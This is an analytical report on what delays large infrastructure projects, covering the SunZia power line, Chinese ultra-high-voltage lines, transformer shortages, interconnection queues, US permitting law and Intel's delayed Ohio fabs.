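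Construction is easier to speed up because crews can work on many stretches at once, but the line can't carry power until every stretch is finished.

### SunZia: fifteen years of preparation, three of building

SunZia is a 550-mile (885 km) power line from central New Mexico to south-central Arizona, built together with a 3,650 MW wind farm. Development began in 2008 and construction in 2023, as Groom (2026) reports in *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades*. The project became fully operational in June 2026.

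| Period | Stage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to January 2015 | First federal review | About 6 years |
| January 2015 to March 2020 | Federal land agreement, setback in New Mexico, search for a new route | About 5 years |
| March 2020 to May 2023 | Second federal review, approvals by both states | About 3 years |
| September 2023 to June 2026 | Construction and testing | 2 years 9 months |

The dates come mainly from *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise*, by the senator's office, and the Bureau of Land Management's *SunZia Frequently Asked Questions for Record of Decision Notice of Availability* (2023). The bureau manages federal land, including 183 miles of the first approved route. Heinrich campaigned for the line, so his office stresses his part in it, but the main dates in its account agree with the bureau's.

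A dispute between federal agencies took up much of the first review. In 2011, the White House chose SunZia as one of seven lines for faster review. The Department of Defense accepted the preferred route that year on the condition that part of it be moved north. In May 2012, it withdrew its support because the line might interfere with missile tests at White Sands. The two sides needed two more years and a classified technical study to agree to bury five miles of the line. The bureau approved the project in January 2015.

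New Mexico's utility regulator then dismissed SunZia's application because it didn't specify the route precisely enough. (Heinrich's office dates this to 2017, but the newspaper story it links to is from September 2018.) The developer worked with conservation groups on a new route that followed existing power lines through a wildlife refuge and avoided the disputed military area. The new route changed only part of the line but still needed a second federal environmental review. The Bureau of Land Management approved the changes in May 2023, but it wouldn't let work on them start until SunZia had every other federal, state, local and private permission for the whole project.

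The two federal reviews took about nine years in total, so halving both would have saved four or five years out of 18. The gap between them had more to do with the state and the route. The developer itself also changed the project, replacing the two alternating-current lines it had originally planned with one direct-current line, which needed a new technical review by the western grid's reliability body. SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026) shows that this review also ended in May 2023, so it probably didn't delay construction.

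Heinrich told Reuters that projects like SunZia should get the right answer in "five, six years, not 17". Five or six years would still be about twice as long as SunZia took to build. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, told Axios (2025) that developers should consult communities earlier and use more state land. Using more state land would also leave developers with fewer owners to negotiate with. SunZia's developers had to deal with private landowners and several levels of government, and they avoided tribal land because approval there can be difficult, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Project Shows Bottleneck Risk in US Clean Energy Shift*.

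### Chinese ultra-high-voltage lines

China's ultra-high-voltage lines run at 800 kilovolts or more. Raising the voltage lowers the current needed to carry the same power, and the heat lost in the wires is proportional to the square of the current. Sending the same power through the same wires at 800 kilovolts instead of SunZia's 525 would cut the loss by 57%.

On 30 December 2025, China's State Grid broke ground on a 700 km line from Inner Mongolia to the region around Beijing. *China begins work on ultra-high voltage transmission project* (Zheng, 2025) reports that the company expects to open the line by 2027, which would mean at most two years of construction. On another line, from Ningxia to Hunan, State Grid connected the section in Hubei province after 18 months, according to Power Line's *SGCC advances three ±800 UHVDC projects across China* (2025).

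Reports of finished sections can make power lines seem quicker to build than they are, because a section is useless until the rest of the line is ready. Construction of the line from Gansu to Zhejiang began in 2024. By mid-2026, State Grid had finished a first section of 136 km in Gansu, mostly across desert, according to Power Line (2026).

SunZia's construction wasn't much slower than that of the Chinese lines. The owner energized the line in 2025, between 16 and 27 months after construction began, and spent the rest of the time on testing and the wind farm. The Chinese builders achieved more for the time, since the line to Beijing will carry 8 GW and SunZia carries 3 GW. But faster construction could have saved SunZia about a year at most. The Chinese figures start at groundbreaking, so they leave out planning and approval.

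Still, there are good reasons to expect the early stages to go faster in China. State Grid is state-owned, its lines are part of a national five-year plan, and the national planning commission approves them, as Global Transmission Report describes. In the United States, a private developer may have to propose a line, find customers for it and then persuade each state separately. A state may see little reason to hurry if most of the electricity goes elsewhere. About two-thirds of the electricity from SunZia will go to California, although the line itself doesn't enter that state.

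Land rights differ too. In China, the state owns urban land and village collectives own most farmland, so the grid company deals mainly with officials and villages. Farmers who use the land can claim compensation but have less power to refuse than American landowners. Wang (2025), in a Chinese university's energy newsletter, attributes America's slow construction to its fragmented grid and decade-long approvals across state lines, and China's speed to its "whole-of-nation" system. A Chinese institution has reason to favor that explanation, but SunZia's history fits it well. The American process also gave people a say they might not have had in China. For example, SunZia moved its line to disturb sandhill cranes less.

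China has also had far more practice than the United States. By the end of 2025, it had completed 46 ultra-high-voltage projects with more than 62,000 km of line, according to Global Transmission Report. Pattern Energy's *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026) describes SunZia as one of the first major high-voltage direct-current systems built in the United States in a generation.

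### Transformers and cables

Waiting for equipment has become a second cause of delay. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) reports that buyers surveyed in 2024 waited two to three years for cables and up to four for large transformers. Average waits had almost doubled since 2021. Direct-current cables took more than five years, but that wait mostly affects undersea and underground lines, because overhead lines such as SunZia use bare wire, which is much simpler to make.

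The IEA's 2026 account of the grid gives no newer waiting times, but it reports that prices of key components have nearly doubled in five years, so buyers are probably still competing for a limited supply. Cables may become easier to get before other components. A cable factory takes three to four years to build, and the IEA lists several expansions due in 2026 and 2027.

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity as it passes between a power station, a long-distance line and a local grid. It has two coils of copper around a steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages:

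output voltage ÷ input voltage = turns on the output coil ÷ turns on the input coil

With 100 turns on one coil and 2,000 on the other, a transformer raises 25 kilovolts to 500.

Workers build the core of a large transformer by cutting and stacking thin sheets of a special steel, whose crystals are aligned so that it magnetises easily. They wind insulated copper into coils, largely by hand, and fit them around the core. The paper insulation then spends days in a heated vacuum, because leftover moisture could cause a short circuit. Workers lower everything into a tank, fill it with oil and test the transformer at well above its normal voltage. If it fails, they may have to take it apart and rewind a coil. The finished transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so delivery also takes planning.

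Manufacturers design most large transformers for a specific site, which makes them hard to build in advance or on an assembly line. To expand production, a manufacturer needs heavy cranes, drying ovens, a high-voltage test hall and workers with long practice at winding coils. It also needs more of the special steel that few mills produce. The IEA notes that grid equipment makers have been through periods of weak orders and low returns, so they want evidence that demand will last before they expand.

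Waits for transformers were only about half as long in 2021, and factories still make them in much the same way, so at least half of a four-year wait is probably time spent in the queue. Standard designs might shorten the queue by letting factories build ahead of orders and utilities share spares.

A four-year wait for a custom transformer needn't delay a line whose permits take ten years, if the developer orders early. But few developers will pay for one while the authorities could still reject the line or change its design. The wait is more likely to delay a data centre, which can be finished in one to three years.

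### More power through existing lines

Owners can avoid most of these delays by upgrading lines that already exist. The IEA compares the options:

| Upgrade | Extra capacity | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that adjust a line's limit to the weather | 20–30% | 1–2 years |
| Devices that steer power onto less busy lines | 10–20% | 2–3 years |
| Better wires on an existing line | 50–100% | 3–4 years |
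| Higher voltage on an existing line | 100–200% | 4–7 years |
| New high-voltage line | Depends on the line | 7 years or more |

Wind and cold air cool the wires, so a line can often carry more than its fixed limit without sagging too low, and sensors help by showing when it can. But the extra capacity can disappear on a hot, still day, when people may need it for air conditioning. New wires are more dependable, but the IEA thinks they would suit only 1% to 5% of the world's grid. Owners also can't add up the percentage gains from these methods, because several relieve the same bottleneck.

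Grid operators can also connect customers sooner if they agree to use or supply less power at busy times. The IEA estimates that such agreements could make room for 750 to 900 GW of projects worldwide, and the technical upgrades for another 450 to 700 GW. More than 2,500 GW of renewable, storage and large-user projects are stuck in queues.

### How the interconnection queue works

In the United States, the developer of a large power station applies to the grid operator, pays a deposit and joins the interconnection queue. The operator simulates the grid with the new plant running, including cases where a line or another power station has failed. If the plant would overload anything, the operator works out what to upgrade and how much the developer must pay. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement or withdraws.

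When one project withdraws, the grid operator may have to redo its study of the others. Suppose four solar farms would together overload a transformer that costs $120 million to replace, so each has to pay $30 million (the numbers are invented). If one withdraws, the other three might have to pay $40 million each, or they might no longer need the new transformer at all. The operator has to repeat the study to find out which. If a second developer then withdraws because $40 million is too much, the last two could face $60 million each, and the operator has to repeat the study again.

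Developers often don't know what a connection will cost until they have applied, so some apply for several sites and keep the cheapest. This makes sense for each developer, but it fills the queue with applications for plants that nobody will build.

At PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, one group of projects shrank from 306 in the first round of studies to 216 in the second and 130 in the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The main studies in those rounds took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or 15 months in total for a project that went through all three.

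Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, collects figures for nearly the whole country. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the lab's July 2026 update, the median time from application to agreement in 2025 was well over three years, and plants took more than five years to start operating. For plants built between 2000 and 2010, the typical time from application to operation was only about 2.1 years, according to PV Tech's *Nearly 1TW of renewables in US interconnection queues*.

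If PJM's 15 months of studies are typical, most of the three years before an agreement is spent waiting for studies to start, repeating them or deciding how to respond to the results. The delay therefore looks easier to reduce than three years of engineering work would be. Many operators are already trying to speed up their studies with automation and AI software.

Only 13% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The queue didn't necessarily cause these withdrawals, because many of the projects also lacked land, permits, buyers or finance. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement, when developers already know what the connection will cost. At the 13% completion rate, the 2,061 GW in the queue at the end of 2025 would produce about 270 GW of working plants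 and storage.

The queue has been shrinking since it peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Federal reforms that took effect in most regions in 2024 require grid operators to study projects in groups and to ask developers for stronger evidence that they are serious. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The company, which sells data on the queues, thinks the reforms are working.

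That figure would probably have fallen anyway, because once the oldest doubtful projects have left, the next ones to withdraw are bound to be newer. The company's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) also links the surge of withdrawals in late 2025 to a new tax law. Berkeley Lab says it is too early to judge the reforms. A shorter wait for the plants that get built would be better evidence that they are working.

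### The Texas data centre pause

Large electricity users also have to wait for a connection. In August 2026, more than 1,800 projects wanted to connect to the main Texas grid, requesting a total of 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand is 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Developers are unlikely to build most of this, but the operator, ERCOT, can't easily tell which projects are real.

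ERCOT was about to study the largest requests together, in a first group called Batch Zero. To take part, most projects had to provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). Ten days later, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit the data centres in the queue and approve no more connections until they finished the audit. ERCOT then postponed Batch Zero.

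The audit covers financing, ownership, water, noise and traffic as well as electricity, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects, but the order changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026). By November, the number of projects under review had grown to 465.

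Developers can avoid Texas's pause on data center grid connections by building in parts of the state outside ERCOT's grid or by generating all their own power, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). Developers that choose gas turbines may have to wait for those instead.

Under draft rules, a project that withdrew from the queue would also have to cover the utility's costs and would get back only 20% of its remaining security. A 500 MW data centre would have put up $25 million and could lose $20 million or more of it. That should discourage speculative applications, but it also gives developers who have already paid a reason to keep doubtful projects in the queue. Regulators were under pressure to make the refund more generous.

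In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits for data centres. Texas resumed work on those permits in November, after ERCOT finished collecting information, and approved an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

This didn't by itself reopen the grid to new data centres. ERCOT planned to report its findings on 10 December and discuss them with regulators a week later, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then, Abbott had lost re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January 2027 and has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes stricter rules, so the wait could continue well after the audit ends.

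## How much delay comes from permits?

Permits can hold up a long power line for years. They add little delay to a gas-fired power station if its owner orders the turbine early, because the turbine takes longer to arrive than the permits. For a new fab, the delay is probably months rather than years, but nobody has measured it well.

### What permits decide

A large plant usually needs several permits from different authorities. A local government decides whether the plant can go on the site and whether the building will be safe. A state agency limits what the plant can release into the air and water. If the work would fill a wetland or harm a protected species, a federal agency may have to approve it too.

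The developer first prepares an application, which can include surveys of wildlife, groundwater and traffic. Extra staff can't speed up all of this work. If biologists have to count birds in the nesting season and miss it, they wait a year. The agency then checks that the application is complete, reviews it and asks the public to comment. It may ask for changes to the plant, which engineers then have to design. After approval, opponents can sue, and a judge who finds a mistake can make the agency repeat part of the work.

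A permit delays a project most when the developer can't start work without it. US air pollution rules, for example, generally forbid construction of a large polluting plant until it has an air permit. Where the rules are looser, crews can clear and level the site while the authority is still deciding.

### How long federal reviews take

The best permitting records cover reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve, fund or build it. For routine work, an agency can use a categorical exclusion, meaning it has already decided that projects of that kind do little harm. If it isn't sure whether a project's effects will be significant, it writes a short environmental assessment. Projects likely to have significant effects need an environmental impact statement. The median statement was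 490 pages long in 2016, according to the think tank R Street Institute (2021).

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, published the latest official figures in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council measures the time from an agency's public notice that it will prepare a statement to the final version.

| Year of final statement | Finished within two years | Median time (years) |
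|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 2021 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2019 | 24% | 3.6 |

Of the 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 542 took two years or less, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

The council published these figures in the last week of the Biden administration, after changing its method. It now counts until the final statement rather than the agency's formal decision, which typically comes about three months later, so reviews look shorter. Even by the old method, the median fell from 3.5 years in 2010–2018 to 2.5 in 2021–2024.

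The cause of the improvement is less clear. The median fell by 17 months between 2019 and 2024, but about 13 months of that drop had happened by 2021, and Congress didn't set a two-year deadline for impact statements until 2023. The figures leave out the time an applicant waits for the agency to publish its first notice. Agencies also don't consistently record pauses, so a four-year review may include a year in which the developer was redesigning the project.

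Only about 1% of NEPA analyses are full impact statements; the rest are exclusions or short assessments. That share counts every project equally, from minor road repairs to power stations, and a large power line across federal land is far more likely to need a full statement than the 1% suggests. Short assessments are quicker than full statements. Those that the Department of Transportation both started and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average, although this excludes any still unfinished at the end of 2023.

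### Why 4.5 years is the wrong figure for a fab

Epoch AI warned that permits and other work before construction could add years to a new fab, and cited an average NEPA review of about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. It expected reviews to matter less in the current political climate. In April 2026, ACEC, a trade group for engineering firms, wrote in *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* that the average impact statement "now exceeds 4.5 years". But on the same measure, the average for 2021–2024 was 3.8 years.

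The average also overstates how long a typical review takes, because a few very slow reviews pull it up. For 2010 to 2017, the Council on Environmental Quality (2018) found the same mean of 4.5 years but a median of 3.6 years, and a quarter of the statements took less than 2.2 years.

Most fabs don't need an impact statement. They usually stand on private land, so NEPA applies only if a federal agency helps pay for the plant or has to approve part of it. The 4.5-year average also covers government regulations and plans for managing public land, which have little in common with a factory. Exyte estimates that American fabs start construction after 14 months of permits and design, which would be impossible if they typically went through a 4.5-year review.

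State and local permits matter more for fabs, but no comparable national record tracks how long they take, and VerWey's data start only when construction begins.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations in 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations* (2026). NEPA stayed in force, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that each agency now mainly follows its own procedures. This could speed up reviews that involve one agency and complicate those that involve several.

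The House passed a permitting bill in December 2025, and on 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a broader one, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It is the biggest change to federal permitting in decades, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176.

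Some of the new deadlines will probably save little time. The act gives agencies two years to finish impact statements, which was already the limit, and one year to finish short assessments. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* reports that in most cases agencies will also have 120 days after a review to decide whether to approve the project. The median time between review and decision has been less than three months, so this deadline mainly affects the slowest decisions. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) reports that the limit for consultations on endangered species falls from 90 days to 60.

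Exempting projects from review could save more time. Under the bill as introduced, federal loans and grants to private parties would no longer trigger a NEPA review unless the government had substantial control over how the money was used, according to National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). The Senate later put two transport loan programmes back under review. If the rest of that provision works as written, a federally subsidised chip factory would usually need a federal review only if it also needed a federal permit.

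Some factories and data centres will also avoid a slow water permit. A developer can now fill up to two acres of streams and wetlands, four times the old limit, without an individual permit, according to *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the bill.

The gains for long power lines could be larger. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can now approve more interstate lines when a state fails to act, so a line like SunZia might get past a setback with a state regulator. Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk* cites an NRDC analysis estimating that lines that used to take a decade or more could take half as long. The estimate deserves some weight because NRDC opposed the bill and had no reason to exaggerate its benefits, but it is still a forecast.

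Nobody can have measured the effect of a law signed in December 2026. The earlier changes are also hard to judge, because the Council on Environmental Quality had published no newer timelines by August 2026. The first new figures will include many reviews that began under the old rules.

### How lawsuits add delay

Lawsuits affect a substantial minority of projects. Opponents sued over 28% of the major American transport and energy projects that needed an impact statement before the developer could build and that finished their federal review between 2010 and 2018. Solar projects had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds, compared with 31% for power lines. Almost nine in ten of the lawsuits included a claim that the agency had violated NEPA.

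Courts rarely halted projects on NEPA grounds alone, even before the new law, according to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the text the Senate passed. But opponents had six years to sue, and throughout that time lenders had to consider that a judge might cancel the approval.

The new law cuts the deadline for most of these challenges from six years to 150 days. If a court finds a NEPA review inadequate, it can send the approval back for correction within 180 days but can't cancel the approval, and construction can continue. The law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson calls the shorter deadline perhaps the most important change for energy projects. The firm expects the ban on cancelling approvals to matter more than the new limits on halting construction.

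They also expect opponents to adapt. Judges can still stop a project for violating other federal laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, so more lawsuits will probably rely on those. People who want to sue over a NEPA review must first have raised their objections in detailed comments, so agencies will have to deal with longer comments. That would move some of the delay from the courts to the review.

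### Nuclear licences

A nuclear reactor needs a licence as well as an environmental review, and builders can't start on the reactor building without permission. In March 2008, Vogtle's owners applied for a combined licence to build and operate two reactors. They received it almost four years later, in February 2012. But the detailed design was still unfinished when construction began, so a faster licence might only have let crews start earlier with even less of the design finished.

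Approval has been quicker for the small reactor at Clinch River. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied for a construction permit in May 2025 and got it in September 2026, about 16 months later. However, the regulator had already approved the site in 2019, and this permit, unlike Vogtle's licence, doesn't cover operation. The 2026 law also changes nuclear licensing (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*), but those changes came too late to affect Clinch River's permit.

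### Germany and Taiwan

In Germany, a large factory usually needs a permit under the federal pollution control law. This permit replaces several others, including the building permit, so the developer deals mainly with one authority. The authority should decide within seven months of receiving a complete application, although it can take longer in difficult cases. As in the United States, the official period excludes the time it takes to complete the application.

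German developers can also start building before they have the full permit. If the authority expects to approve the plant, it can allow early construction at the developer's risk. The developer has to promise to restore the site if the authority refuses the permit. Much of the permit review then no longer delays the project, but only developers who can afford to lose what they have spent can use this option.

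Taiwan avoids much of the delay by preparing sites in advance. Most of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are in science parks, where the government has already assembled the land, built roads and utilities, and put the whole park through environmental review. The park's administration also handles many of the remaining permits. According to Exyte, construction can start after 6 months in Taiwan, compared with 10 in Europe.

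Part of Taiwan's advantage comes from how the time is counted. The government may have spent years planning and reviewing a park before a chipmaker chose a plot in it, and those years aren't included in the fab's timeline. The chipmaker still opens its fab sooner, provided the park has room.

Countries with stricter environmental review laws aren't always slower to build. In Taiwan, a negative review can block a project, whereas NEPA only requires an American agency to study the harm before it decides.

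### When permits are on the critical path

If every permit arrived on the day the developer applied, the time saved would depend on what else the project was waiting for. The savings below are rough judgements, and the permit time for a gas plant is a guess.

| Project | Time for permits | Other main wait | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long power line | Often most of a decade, including land rights | Little until the route is settled | Years |
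| Solar farm that needs an impact statement | About 2.5 years | Over 3 years for a connection agreement | None to 2.5 years |
| Gas-fired power station | 1–3 years | 3–5 years for a large turbine | None, if ordered early |
| New American fab | Part of the 14 months before construction | Design, in the same 14 months | Months |
| New tools in an existing fab | Short | 12–18 months or more for the tools | Little |

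Transmission lines are the clearest case of delay from permits, because the developer can't finish the design, buy all the land or start construction until the authorities accept a route. The SunZia line spent about nine years in federal reviews, and equipment lead times were too short to explain that wait.

For a solar farm, the order of the applications matters more. A developer who applies for the federal permit and the grid connection on the same day could get the permit first. A developer who waits to learn what the connection will cost before paying for environmental studies would take more than five years to get both.

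To save time, the gas plant's owner has to reserve a turbine before the permit arrives, which means risking a deposit of up to a quarter of the turbine's price. Waiting two years for the permit before ordering would delay the turbine by at least two years, and by more if the queue grew. The permit would then hold up the whole project instead of overlapping with the wait for the turbine. A quick, reliable refusal would also help, because the owner could try another site before committing to a turbine.

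It is hard to say how much permits delay fabs and data centres. Developers often prepare drawings, negotiate with utilities and apply for permits at the same time, and public records rarely show which of these finished last. Better evidence may be coming for energy projects. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, has begun to analyse a large new collection of federal review documents in *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026).

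### Is environmental review worth the time?

People who want less review argue that agencies do far more of it than they need to. Katherine Scarlett, who heads the Council on Environmental Quality, said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* that agencies often choose a full impact statement without taking a hard look at the project. The Institute for Progress considers NEPA reviews burdensome and vulnerable to lawsuits (*How the Permitting Deal Works*, 2026). The two problems can reinforce each other, because an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to study even trivial objections. Once the review is done, the agency can still approve a harmful project.

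Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that permits were holding up more than a trillion dollars of projects that already had funding lined up. The CBS News report doesn't list the projects, so the figure is hard to check. It would also overstate the potential gain from faster permitting if it includes projects that would still have to wait for turbines or a grid connection.

Supporters of review point out that it can improve a project, as when SunZia moved its line to disturb fewer cranes. It also gives people near the site a chance to object before construction starts. NRDC cites a data centre on public land in Nevada that a judge stopped because the Trump administration had tried to rush it through. NRDC argues that under the new law, judges couldn't stop a project even if an agency skipped the required review completely.

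The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data showing that NEPA played a significant role. But a lack of data doesn't show that reviews don't cause delay. The group's claim is more plausible for federal decisions as a whole, most of which get only a brief review, than for long power lines.

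Careful review might also prevent lawsuits. R Street Institute found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face lawsuits as other agencies, and that agencies won more often in court when they had spent longer preparing the review. These patterns may reflect the projects more than the reviews, because logging in national forests attracts lawsuits however carefully the agency studies it.

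Even if longer reviews do prevent lawsuits, they may not save time. Suppose six more months of review cut the chance of a lawsuit from 28% to 20%, the same ratio as R Street's. The longer review would save time on average only if each lawsuit it prevented would have caused more than six years of delay. Few lawsuits take that long, so the better argument for the extra six months is that they might prevent environmental damage, which is much harder to measure.

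The new law generally stops agencies from revoking permits already in force, with exceptions for fraud, violations of law and immediate threats to health, safety or the environment. Developers want this protection because a new administration could otherwise cancel a half-built wind farm. Critics quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026) call these "forever permits", because a later government would also find it hard to correct a bad decision.

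Agencies might be able to avoid some of the delay without weakening their reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress has to give agencies enough money and staff to do permitting well. If applications spend months waiting for a specialist to read them, hiring more specialists would shorten the wait without making the review less thorough. A deadline without extra staff could lead an agency to rush the review or delay starting it. For renewable projects on federal land, the new law limits how long an agency can take to start a review, but Cox, Castle & Nicholson warn that local staff could still stall a project by deferring a decision.

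## How do financing and uncertain demand delay projects?

Intel planned to start making chips at a new site near Columbus, Ohio, at the end of 2025, but it now expects to open the first of two fabs there in 2030 or 2031. Its executives have mostly attributed the delay to money and customers, not permits or late equipment. Intel chose to slow the work because it didn't want to pay for capacity before it had buyers.

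### What owners and lenders want first

Owners rarely make a final investment decision until they know who will buy the output, whether the authorities will approve the plant, what the main equipment will cost and how much subsidy they will get. Lenders want to know the same things, preferably from signed contracts. A bank that lends to a single power station usually depends on that station's income for repayment, so it wants a long-term buyer for the electricity and a secure supply of fuel. A large company can pay from its own cash, but its board will ask similar questions.

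These conditions can delay one another. A customer may not sign without an opening date, which the owner can't give without a delivery slot for the equipment. The manufacturer wants a deposit for that slot, and the lender won't provide the money until the customer has signed. Price quotes also expire, so a late permit can force the owner to negotiate again.

Waiting can be sensible even when a project looks profitable. As an invented example, suppose a plant costs $10 billion and will be worth $18 billion if demand is strong and $4 billion if it is weak, with equal chances. Building now would earn $1 billion on average. An owner who could learn which it would be by waiting a year would build only if demand was strong, earning $8 billion half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages $4 billion, or $3.7 billion when discounted for one year at 8%. If a customer guaranteed strong demand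 in advance, building now would earn $8 billion and waiting would reduce that.

### What time adds to the cost

Delay is cheap before an owner has spent much and expensive afterwards, because the owner pays interest on the money or gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. Suppose an owner spends a total of S evenly over T years, at an interest rate of r. Money spent at time t gathers interest for the remaining T − t years, so it grows by a factor of e^(r(T − t)). Adding this up over the whole period gives:

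cost at completion = S(e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

| Time to build | Added by interest at 4% | At 8% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 years | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| 5 years | 11% | 23% | 37% |
| 10 years | 23% | 53% | 93% |

The result depends only on the interest rate r multiplied by the construction time T, so doubling either one adds the same amount. This is a large part of why a reactor that takes as long as Vogtle's did is so expensive.

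Spending on real projects is uneven. Suppose a $20 billion fab takes four years to build, and the owner spends $5 billion on the building over the first three years and $15 billion on tools in the last. At 8%, interest adds about 9% to the cost, compared with 18% if the spending were even. If the finished fab stood idle for a year, interest would add another $1.8 billion. An owner who doubts demand therefore has a strong reason to stop before buying the tools.

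### Intel's Ohio fabs

Intel (2022) announced the Ohio project as a $20 billion investment in two fabs. The planned cost has since risen to more than $28 billion, and the dates have moved several times.

| Date of plan | Intel's target for the first fab |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Production at the end of 2025 |
| Early 2024 | Construction complete in late 2026 |
| Later revision | Construction complete in 2027 or 2028 |
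| February 2025 | Construction complete in 2030, operation in 2030 or 2031 |
| October 2026 | Same as February 2025 |

The second fab is due to open in 2032. The 2027–28 target comes from Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade*, and the October 2026 status comes from Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*.

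Intel's original goal of 2025 was probably too optimistic. In WVXU's *Intel announces delay to opening of New Albany plant* (2024), an Intel spokesperson called it "aggressive," said the company hadn't recently changed its pace, and said fabs typically take three to five years to build from groundbreaking. Intel broke ground in late 2022, so at a typical pace it would have finished between late 2025 and late 2027. The slowdown therefore accounts for roughly two to five years of the delay.

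Intel's reasons became more explicit over time. In *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update*, its manufacturing chief, Chandrasekaran (2025), told employees that the company wanted to match the start of production to its own needs and market demand. In July 2025, Tan (2025), who had become chief executive that March, wrote in *Steps in the Right Direction* that Intel had "invested too much, too soon – without adequate demand". He cancelled planned projects in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio further, though ENR's *Intel Again Eases Construction Pace on $28B Ohio Chip Plants* reports that he gave no new completion dates. He also made investment in Intel's next manufacturing process, 14A, depend on confirmed customer commitments.

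Subsidies probably mattered less than customers. By February 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of the $7.8 billion due from the federal chip programme, according to ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio*. At least $1.5 billion of the full amount was meant for Ohio, only about 5% of the cost of the two fabs, so even prompt payment would have done little to make up for a shortage of buyers.

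Progress also appears slow when measured in labour hours. Crews had worked about 6.4 million hours by early 2025, equivalent to around 1,400 people working full-time since groundbreaking. Exyte estimates that one large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours. Some of the gap is normal, because early groundwork needs fewer people than fitting out a cleanroom.

Intel had spent more than $5 billion on the site by the end of 2025, according to WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). At 8%, tying up $5 billion costs about $0.4 billion a year, and tying up the other $23 billion would cost another $1.9 billion. For a company that expected weak demand, leaving the fabs half-built was much cheaper than finishing them.

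But demand turned out to be strong, and in October 2026 Tan said he was "disappointed" that Intel couldn't meet it (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*). Intel's data centre revenue had grown by nearly 80% in a year. Its chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, said the company was "exploring opportunities to accelerate in Ohio" (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*).

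An Ohio fab would not necessarily have prevented the shortage. The scarcest server chips use an older process called Intel 3, and most of their production is in Ireland. Intel was planning to take some of its newer 18A production in Oregon offline to make more of these server chips. It was also short of substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. A new fab could have given Intel more room to rearrange production, but it wouldn't have supplied substrates.

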